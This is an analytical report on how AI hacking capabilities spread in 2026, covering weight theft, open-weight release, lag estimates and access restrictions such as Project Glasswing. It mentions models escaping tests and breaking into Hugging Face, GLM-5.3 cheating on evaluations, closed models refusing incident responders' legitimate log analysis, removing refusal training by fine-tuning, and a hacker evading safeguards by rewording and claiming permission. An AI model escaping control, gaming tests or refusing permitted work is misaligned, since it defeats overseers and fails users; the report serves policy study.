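A thief who copies the weights gets the whole capability at once and can remove the safeguards without time pressure. The thief might be an employee with legitimate access, or an intruder who has reached the machines that store the weights through the company's network. The best-documented incidents of 2026, though, exposed something other than weights.

In March Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, because of a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The code revealed some of the company's engineering but did not let anyone run Claude independently. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that outsiders gained access to the restricted Mythos model in April by guessing where it was located. They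 could use the model until Anthropic revoked their access, but they did not obtain its weights. The incident is embarrassing for a company guarding its most sensitive product, but it is only indirect evidence about the security of the weights, which a developer can protect separately.

The developer's own security is the control here. It can reduce the number of people and programs that can read the weights file, monitor those that still can, and limit how much data leaves the machines. Limiting data works because the files are so large. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights would be 2.8 terabytes. If a developer allowed only 10 gigabytes a day out of the machines holding such a file, copying it over the network would take 280 days. The limit would not stop someone who carries out a disk or has taken over the system that enforces it.

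Governments also threaten thieves with prosecution. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Prosecution may deter an employee but will have little effect on a foreign intelligence service. Yusuf Mahmood, who testified to a congressional committee in April 2026, expects efforts to steal American AI to escalate and to draw substantial support from China's security apparatus.

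### Open-weight release

Publishing the weights gives the capability to everyone who has the hardware to run the model. The developer cannot recall the copies or monitor how people use them. Filters that check requests and answers are separate programs, so a user who runs the model can leave them out.

Refusal training is only slightly harder to remove. A developer shows the model many dangerous requests paired with refusals and adjusts the weights until it declines such requests. This mostly changes how the model tends to respond and leaves much of the underlying knowledge in the weights, so anyone who has them can train the model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of published text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that ordinary fine-tuning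 can weaken safeguards by accident, and that one person who removes them can share the altered model with many others. They also note that the largest frontier models take so much compute to run and modify that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not block requests to develop attacks and that the model helped without objection, so nobody needed to remove the safeguards first.

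Any developer with a good enough model decides whether to publish its weights, and that decision is the control on this route. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, observes that government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised restrictions on frontier open-weight releases as one of the strongest safeguards available, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use them. A developer can also offer the model as a service and watch for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. Moonshot did something like this with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, although it published the weights less than two weeks after launching the service.

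### Removing the dangerous material before release

If refusals can be removed so easily, a developer might try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro and published the result, which few developers have done. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws had grown steadily during training. Moonshot traced the growth to security-related text in the training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both before training the release version but kept the general programming material.

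The company then compared the two versions on an internal test, in which the model had three attempts to turn recently disclosed flaws in real software into working attacks. The version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81%. Maier points out that the released model is still substantially stronger than K3 at this kind of work, so removing the material cancelled only part of the improvement. The removal also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which might matter to an attacker who gets only a few tries. Most attackers can keep trying, however, and in UK tests in December the released model still matched Mythos at hacking.

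Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability with an open-weight model, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The removal may also have had less effect because it came late in training. K3.1 Pro started from the same base model as K3, with whatever that model had already learned.

Filtering appears to work better in biology, at least in some experiments. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites several studies in which filtering the initial training data greatly reduced what models knew about topics relevant to biological weapons. One 2025 method used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. But OpenAI researchers examined a version of filtering for gpt-oss and found it ineffective. So far, the effects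 of filtering have lasted better when it removes an entire scientific field than when it targets a niche topic or a general habit such as toxicity. Filtering therefore looks less promising for cyber, where the knowledge a model needs to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge it needs to write and repair it.

Researchers are also working on tamper-resistant training. They usually imitate an attacker during training, repeatedly fine-tuning the model towards the forbidden behaviour and then adjusting it so that this fine-tuning works less well. Related "unlearning" methods try to erase knowledge the model already has, which has proved difficult. No method makes a model permanently safe to publish, because an attacker who has the weights can undo any safeguard with enough data and fine-tuning. The realistic goal is to make this expensive. Raising the cost from a few dollars to a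 few million would still exclude most criminals but would not stop a government.

### When several routes are open at once

Closing one route buys less time than its importance might suggest. Suppose a rival could get a capability by distillation after 12 months on average, by independent development after 24, or by theft after 24. (These numbers are invented.) Suppose also that the routes are independent of one another, and that each has a constant chance of succeeding in any given month, however much time has already passed. A route with a mean time of $T$ months then succeeds at a rate of $1/T$ per month, and the rates add:

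$$\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{24} + \frac{1}{24} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

The mean time until the first success is 6 months. If the developer makes theft of the weights impossible, the total rate falls to $1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8$, and the mean time rises only to 8 months. Stopping distillation instead would raise the mean to 12 months, and stopping both would raise it to 24, so blocking one route adds more delay when others are already blocked.

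Neither assumption is quite true. Independent development becomes more likely as costs fall, so its rate rises over time, and long delays are less likely than the formula implies. The routes also affect one another. Distillers and ordinary customers use the same networks of fraudulent accounts, so shutting one down can narrow both routes and achieve more than the sum implies. Substitution has the opposite effect, because a company that can no longer distil a model has more reason to steal it, just as Zhipu turned to a less protected model when Fable's safeguards hindered it.

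The calculation also covers only the first rival to succeed. Most people can neither develop the capability nor steal it, so they get it when someone who has it publishes the weights. If the rival needs 6 months on average and publishes 3 months later, the public gets the capability after an average of 9 months. The original developer can slow the rival down, but the delay before publication depends on the rival, a company that may be in another country and may see publishing as its best way to compete.

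## How long do open-weight models take to catch up?

In 2026, open-weight models took roughly four to seven months to match the best closed models at hacking. The main published estimates fall within that range, although the testers used different tasks and there is little agreement on whether the lag is shrinking. For a capability that spreads by open-weight release, the lag is a fair estimate of $G$, the time from its first demonstration to general availability.

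### Turning a score into months

Testers give an open-weight model a set of tasks, find the earliest closed model that did equally well, and compare the release dates. For example, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released on 16 June 2026, did about as well on one set of hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February. The difference is 131 days, or a little over four months. In general, if an open model released at time $t_o$ scores $s$, and $C(t)$ is the best score of any closed model released by time $t$, then

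$$G = t_o - \min\{t : C(t) \ge s\}.$$

Closed models come out one at a time, so $C(t)$ rises in steps, and a small change in $s$ can change the calculated gap by months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of general ability, gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, has 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released more than eight months earlier, has 150. K2.6 is five months behind if it is matched with Gemini 3 Pro, but with a score two points lower it would have been matched with GPT-5 and been more than eight months behind. Epoch's margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so a gap calculated from a single model is very imprecise.

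Analysts can also count forwards, from the date the first closed model reaches a score to the date the first open model does. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* does this with WeirdML, a test built from unusual machine-learning problems, but warns that there is very little data to extrapolate from. If analysts leave out the scores that no open model has reached yet, the average lag comes out too short. Counting backwards has the same problem, though less visibly, because it only covers scores that open models have already reached.

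### The UK study of July 2026

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it considered the candidates for best open-weight model at hacking. It used 70 narrow tasks: 18 for technical people without security training, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four difficulty levels. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

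The open-weight models did less well on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which each model tried ten times with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, so AISI's headline figure of four to seven months fits V4-Pro only on the narrow tasks. AISI gives less weight to results on simulated networks like this one because it has far fewer of them than narrow tasks.

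AISI compared these results with internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, which had lagged by six to ten months. US government tests from the same year are consistent with that lag. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, scored below Claude Opus 4 on both of its hacking benchmarks, with 50.5 against 66.7 on one and 40.0 against 46.9 on the other. Opus 4 was five and a half months older, so Kimi K2 Thinking lagged by more than that. The gap probably narrowed, but the evidence is thin because AISI's ranges for 2025 and 2026 overlap and the later one is based on two models.

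The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI compared the models using the same number of tokens, but the gap may be smaller at equal spending, because an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs won't help much, though, if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

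### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI's July study covered open-weight models that had caught up with the best closed models of the previous winter. It did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, and the next test suggested that they had not yet done so.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets the flawed software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of milestones it reaches. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76% for the leading US models. K3 never reached the most serious milestone, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the leading US models reached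 it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had finished six and seven times.

The joint assessment does not convert K3's scores into months, and the lag depends on which result one uses. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that closed models first finished "The Last Ones" in April, when Mythos Preview did so in three runs out of ten and GPT-5.5 in two. Measured by first completion, K3 was about three months behind. But K3 averaged 17 steps across its ten runs, well short of Mythos Preview's 22 and barely above the 16 of the best model before it, which implies a longer lag.

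The large difference in ExploitBench scores is also compatible with an ordinary lag in months. If the closed frontier gains $r$ points a month and open models are $G$ months behind, the difference in scores is roughly $rG$. In spring 2026, AISI measured some of its largest jumps ever, so $r$ was unusually high and the gap in points would have grown much wider even if $G$ stayed constant.

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, about four months after Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that both models are strong at building complete attacks without human help, and that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". It also cites a September assessment in which CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's comparison needs outside support because the company competes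 with Zhipu and had justified restricting Mythos Preview by predicting that others would catch up.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks. In separate evaluations, however, the model broke the test's instructions. If a model gets the right answer by a forbidden shortcut, its score overstates the skill the test was meant to measure.

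### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the forecast for 2027

AISI published the latest result, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), on 8 December. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights in November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot had cut hacking data from the model's training. AISI tested both models on three new ranges with better security than "The Last Ones".

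*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests of both models on "Doing Life", a small corporate network with antivirus software on every machine and the weaker login methods turned off. The attack has 23 steps and begins inside the network, and each model could use up to 200 million tokens per attempt. K3.1 Pro finished in 3 of 10 attempts and reached step 20 on average, while Mythos 5 finished in 2 of 10 and reached step 19 on average. In an advanced version, the model starts outside the network with no password and only a vulnerable website to attack. K3.1 Pro finished this version in 1 of 10 attempts. Mythos 5 never finished it, though it once reached step 21. Each success cost K3.1 Pro about $42.

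Each of the two models tried 12 times to break into "Zero Energy", a network with no planted way in and no known weakness, and failed every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke in on every run they completed.

Ten attempts are too few to show that two models are equal. With 3 successes in 10, the true success rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval), and with 2 in 10, from 3% to 56%. AISI acknowledges that it could have missed modest differences. The tests also left out exploit development, the skill on which K3 had been furthest behind.

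Faisal puts the lag at about four and a half months, the time between the release of Mythos 5 and that of K3.1 Pro. That figure is right only if Mythos 5 was the first closed model able to do this well on these ranges. If Mythos Preview could have done so in April, the lag was about six months. Either figure is consistent with AISI's conclusion that the gap has "broadly held" since July. Open-weight models therefore did catch up with the closed models' spring jump, after about the usual lag.

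AISI also cited a forecast by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency. According to Martin, the NCSC expects open-weight models to catch up during 2027 with the best closed models of December 2026. A lag of four to seven months would put that between April and July, so the forecast could come true even if catching up took considerably longer than it has recently. Models able to break into something like "Zero Energy" would then presumably be freely available.

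### Epoch's estimates

Epoch AI measures the lag with indices that combine many benchmarks. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points, on its general index. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points. The lag is longer on its separate cyber index. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scores as high as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

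Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's August launch was January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos-like models had arrived. Anthropic was probably comparing models on one skill, building complete attacks, while Epoch's index averages over several kinds of task. GLM-5.3 could have caught up on that skill without catching up on the other tasks.

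CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model lagged less at hacking than in general, the opposite of what one might conclude about open-weight models from Epoch's figures. GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

| Source | Date of estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
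|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 |
| Faisal, on AISI's tests | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, cyber ranges | About 4.5 |

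The estimates show no obvious trend. Epoch's two general estimates went up by a month while AISI's cyber estimates went down, and a month is well within the error of any of these methods.

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tasks probably matters most. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 75% and GPT-5.5 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 78%. Developers can train on tasks like those in a public benchmark, deliberately or not, but they can't prepare so directly for one they have never seen. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make the lag two months at most, but GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test, which makes the lag more than four months.

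Easy tests hide the gap because both models can solve nearly every problem. On one set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview 95%. Tests that closely match what a developer trained its model to do can even reverse the order. Zhipu had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5.

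General indices can mislead in the same way. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points on its index, two more than GPT-6 Astra. Judged by that index alone, the open-weight model had no lag behind GPT-6 Astra. Yet K3.1 Pro failed all 12 attempts at "Zero Energy", which GPT-6 Astra could reliably complete. For a different kind of task, assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months.

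Testers also have to combine results from models that took different tests. CAISI uses a method inspired by item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $b$. On CAISI's scale, 400 points of ability multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so in simplified form

$$\text{odds of success} = 10^{(\theta - b)/400}.$$

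A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and one rated 400 points above the difficulty solves it ten times for every failure. The method works well when the models have been tested on many of the same tasks. K3's cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error was wider than the others'.

Token limits can make an open-weight model look closer than it is if the closed model would gain more from a higher limit. This seems to matter little on the narrow tasks. When AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task and a larger set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. The limit matters more on the ranges, since Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens.

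On the other hand, the practical lag may be shorter than the measured one, because testers may not draw out a model's full abilities. AISI did not tune its set-up for GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that its developer had supplied. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024 the best software built around a model raised success rates on SWE-bench by almost 40% over a minimal set-up. An attacker who has the weights can spend months on such improvements and can also retrain the model.

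Unreleased models make the true lead longer than the measured one. Tech Jack Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* repeats Epoch's caveat that closed labs keep their most advanced models out of the public comparison. If a lab has a model for $h$ months before anyone outside can test it, an open-weight model matches it $G + h$ months after the capability first existed. Defenders benefit from those extra months only if the lab uses the model to help them or warns them. The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 came from unreleased models, and most operators of the affected systems heard nothing for months.

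For an ordinary customer, though, the gap may be close to zero. CAISI and AISI switched off the closed models' external filters to measure everything the models could do. The Decoder points out that these abilities are nearly impossible to reach through the public versions. K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. Someone without special access to a closed model may therefore already do better with an open-weight one.

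### What a range without defenders cannot show

None of these ranges had people watching the network, so none measured how well a model avoids getting caught. That could change the gap as well as the overall danger. K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts. An attacker who could run it ten times, with the same chance each time, would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65,$$

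which is close to the 60 or 70% that the best closed models managed in a single run. On an undefended network, then, a patient attacker with K3 loses little by using the weaker model. On a defended one, an early failure might set off an alarm and end the campaign, and the more reliable model would have a much larger advantage. It is also possible that the closed models are just as noisy and that defenders would stop both. The ranges cannot distinguish these cases.

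The lack of defences will also make the ranges less useful for measuring the gap as models improve. Once an open-weight and a closed model both finish a range every time, comparing their release dates shows only how long the open-weight model took to reach the top score. The closed model may still be far ahead on harder networks. AISI warned in April that undefended ranges would stop separating the most capable models. The December ranges are an improvement, since models had to get around antivirus software and "Zero Energy" had no planted route. But they still had no incident response or penalty for triggering alerts, and they did not include the cloud services that many companies now depend on.

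### Biology

Comparable measurements for biology are too limited to support an estimate of the gap in months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives biology results for frontier models, but its estimate that open-weight models lag by four to eight months comes from external data on AI in general.

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and with more relevant detail, than the US models it tested. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. The closest thing to a measure of knowledge in the report is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GLM-5.2 scored 91%, about the same as Opus 4.8 and four points below GPT-5.5. It is hard to estimate the lag from scores this close to the maximum, and even harder to tell from multiple-choice questions whether a model can help someone through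 a laboratory procedure.

Frontier models overtook biologists with PhDs on AISI's open-ended questions in early 2024. Open-weight models probably did the same by 2025, unless they lag far more in biology than elsewhere, but the evidence for this is indirect. They might lag more in the dangerous parts of biology if developers filter those out of the training data, which seems to work better in biology than in cyber. To find out, testers would have to give open and closed models the same laboratory-planning and troubleshooting tasks, have experts check the answers, and repeat this with each new release, as AISI now does for hacking.

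## What does restricting a model achieve while the restriction lasts?

In 2026, restricted models gave a few hundred organisations a head start on finding flaws in software, but nobody could fix the flaws nearly as fast as the models found them. The head start was also short, since AISI estimated that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind at hacking.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations instead of selling it to the public. The partners were to use the model to find and fix flaws in software that many others rely on. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more partners from over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many of the new partners were in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that, for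 most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft are among the firms with access (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 bugs in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. That comparison is good evidence that the partners had a capability the public did not, even though Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

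The severity ratings are less reliable. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws in open-source software that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. If Glasswing partners relied on the model's ratings, the true number of serious flaws could be well below 10,000.

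### How many of the flaws got fixed

Anthropic has not said how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners have fixed. Most of the public figures come from a separate effort, in which Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws of every severity by that date, of which 97 had been patched. By 2 November, the dashboard showed 37,966 possible flaws found, 5,087 reported and 629 patched (Anthropic, 2026). The share of reported flaws with a patch had doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting for a patch had tripled.

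The number of people available limits how quickly flaws get fixed, because someone has to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is, write to the maintainer and design a patch. Many maintainers are volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says a serious bug takes two weeks on average to patch, but that average presumably leaves out bugs that haven't been patched yet. Many reports are also a poor use of maintainers' time. Of the 5,087 reports, Anthropic sent 3,225 without an outside check. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

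VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard, and has not been able to reconcile the two. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, presents 217 as the result of the whole project, which can't be right, because Mozilla alone had fixed more than that by May. VulnCheck's point about delay is better supported. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to over 1,600. The longer Anthropic holds a finding, the more likely someone else is to discover the same flaw, and that person may not be a defender.

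The security writer Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic has withheld the details and expects the public to trust it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The industry conventionally keeps a flaw private for 90 days so that attackers can't use it before a patch exists. That gives Anthropic a reasonable excuse for the secrecy, though the excuse was weaker by November.

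One comparison suggests that lack of access to the best model was not what held defenders back. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to the companies repairing their own code.

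Anthropic has since loosened the restriction. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October the company merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals, creating three tiers of access.

### Vetted access at OpenAI and a two-week delay at Zhipu

OpenAI also makes organisations register before they can use its most capable hacking models. In June it made one of them, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and less likely to refuse requests. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the model scored higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, so a defender whom Anthropic had turned away could apply to OpenAI for a model about as good. The same month, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, a programme to make open-source software more secure,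 where the Glasswing backlog was building up.

Safeguards can block defenders during an emergency. In July, OpenAI's escaped test models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions from the attack. They first tried commercial closed models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands, so they completed the analysis with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on their own machines. Nobody has published how often this happens, but an incident responder can't wait days for a company to approve an exception.

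Zhipu tried a much shorter restriction. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested safeguards and gave selected security partners access. Axios reports that Zhipu acknowledged it would have no control over how people used or altered the model once it released them. The company was already selling access to GLM-5.3 through its own service, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so the public had to wait only for a copy it could run privately and strip of safeguards.

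Zhipu's two-week delay is about long enough for a maintainer who starts on the first day to write a patch for one serious bug, but rarely long enough for a hospital to install it. In 2019, OpenAI waited 264 days before publishing the largest version of GPT-2, a far weaker model. Still, Zhipu was slightly more cautious than its closest competitor, Moonshot, which held back Kimi K3's weights for only eleven days after announcing the model.

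### The June 2026 order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to selected Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that pass risky requests about hacking or biology to an older model. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from using either model, including US residents and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

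Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's filters. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic says every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was defending its own product, but CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that applying the same standard to every company would stop practically all new releases, because none can make a model fully resistant to such bypasses.

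On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers in the United States. It withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. At the same time, and perhaps in exchange, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about weaknesses in their safeguards. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time but also flags more ordinary programming by mistake.

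The order may not have stopped any attackers. Anyone who wanted the one attack in Amazon's report could have gotten it from a weaker model. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are much more capable than that report showed, so the order might have prevented worse misuse during those eighteen days, but neither Anthropic nor the government has described any.

The drawbacks are easier to see. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, though those with Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it because the order did not cover older models. SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access eleven days after getting it. At the administration's request, OpenAI first released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Foreign governments learned that Washington could switch off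 a tool they depended on. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* argues that this gives them a strong incentive to build their own models or find another supplier, which would make future American restrictions less effective.

### Whom does a restriction delay?

A restriction helps only if it delays attackers more than it delays defenders, or if the attackers it does stop are dangerous enough that stopping them outweighs the delay to defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a simple mathematical model of this with three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a model or buy resold access. Defenders, such as hospitals and software maintainers, have less money and often can't use those routes. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get.

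Suppose a developer withholds a model. Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of obtaining an adequate substitute at any moment, at a rate of $\lambda$ a year. The chance that a member of the group has a substitute after $t$ years is then

$$a(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}.$$

In his main example $\lambda$ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year,

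$$a_{\text{attackers}} = 1 - e^{-0.95} \approx 0.61, \qquad a_{\text{defenders}} = 1 - e^{-0.70} \approx 0.50.$$

If the developer had published the weights at the start, everybody would have had the capability by then, including the 39% of sophisticated attackers and the 50% of defenders who lacked it under the restriction. If access is equally useful to both groups, the restriction has held back defenders more than the attackers it was aimed at.

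The result depends on which group finds substitutes faster, and nobody has measured that. With the rates Commey chose for illustration, 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publishing would add access for 82% of the attackers and only 22% of the defenders.

Opportunistic attackers can reverse the conclusion even at the original rates. They make little effort to find a substitute, so Commey sets their rate near zero, and publishing adds access for nearly all of them. Let $\phi_D$ be the harm prevented by giving all defenders access, and $\phi_S$ and $\phi_O$ the harm caused by giving it to all sophisticated and all opportunistic attackers. Leaving aside any extra cost of not being able to recall the weights, publishing is better after one year only if

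$$0.50\,\phi_D > 0.39\,\phi_S + 1.00\,\phi_O.$$

If $\phi_D$ and $\phi_S$ are equal, the defenders' advantage is only 0.11 times either one, so opportunistic attackers cancel it if they do about 11% as much harm as sophisticated ones.

That seems quite possible for hacking. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a careless hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave the models vague instructions, and they supplied most of the skill. He left his CV, with his full name, on the server he was attacking from. Few people like him could have stolen a model's weights. But both models were closed, and their developers' safeguards barely slowed him down. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past each by rewording the request and insisting he had permission.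 So restricting who gets a model may do more to stop such people than filtering a public model's answers.

Commey also compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions: keeping a model closed, giving defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with almost none. Keeping the model closed was best in 2.5% of the cases with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Across all cases, keeping the model closed was best in 8% when the range was narrow and 32% when it was wide.

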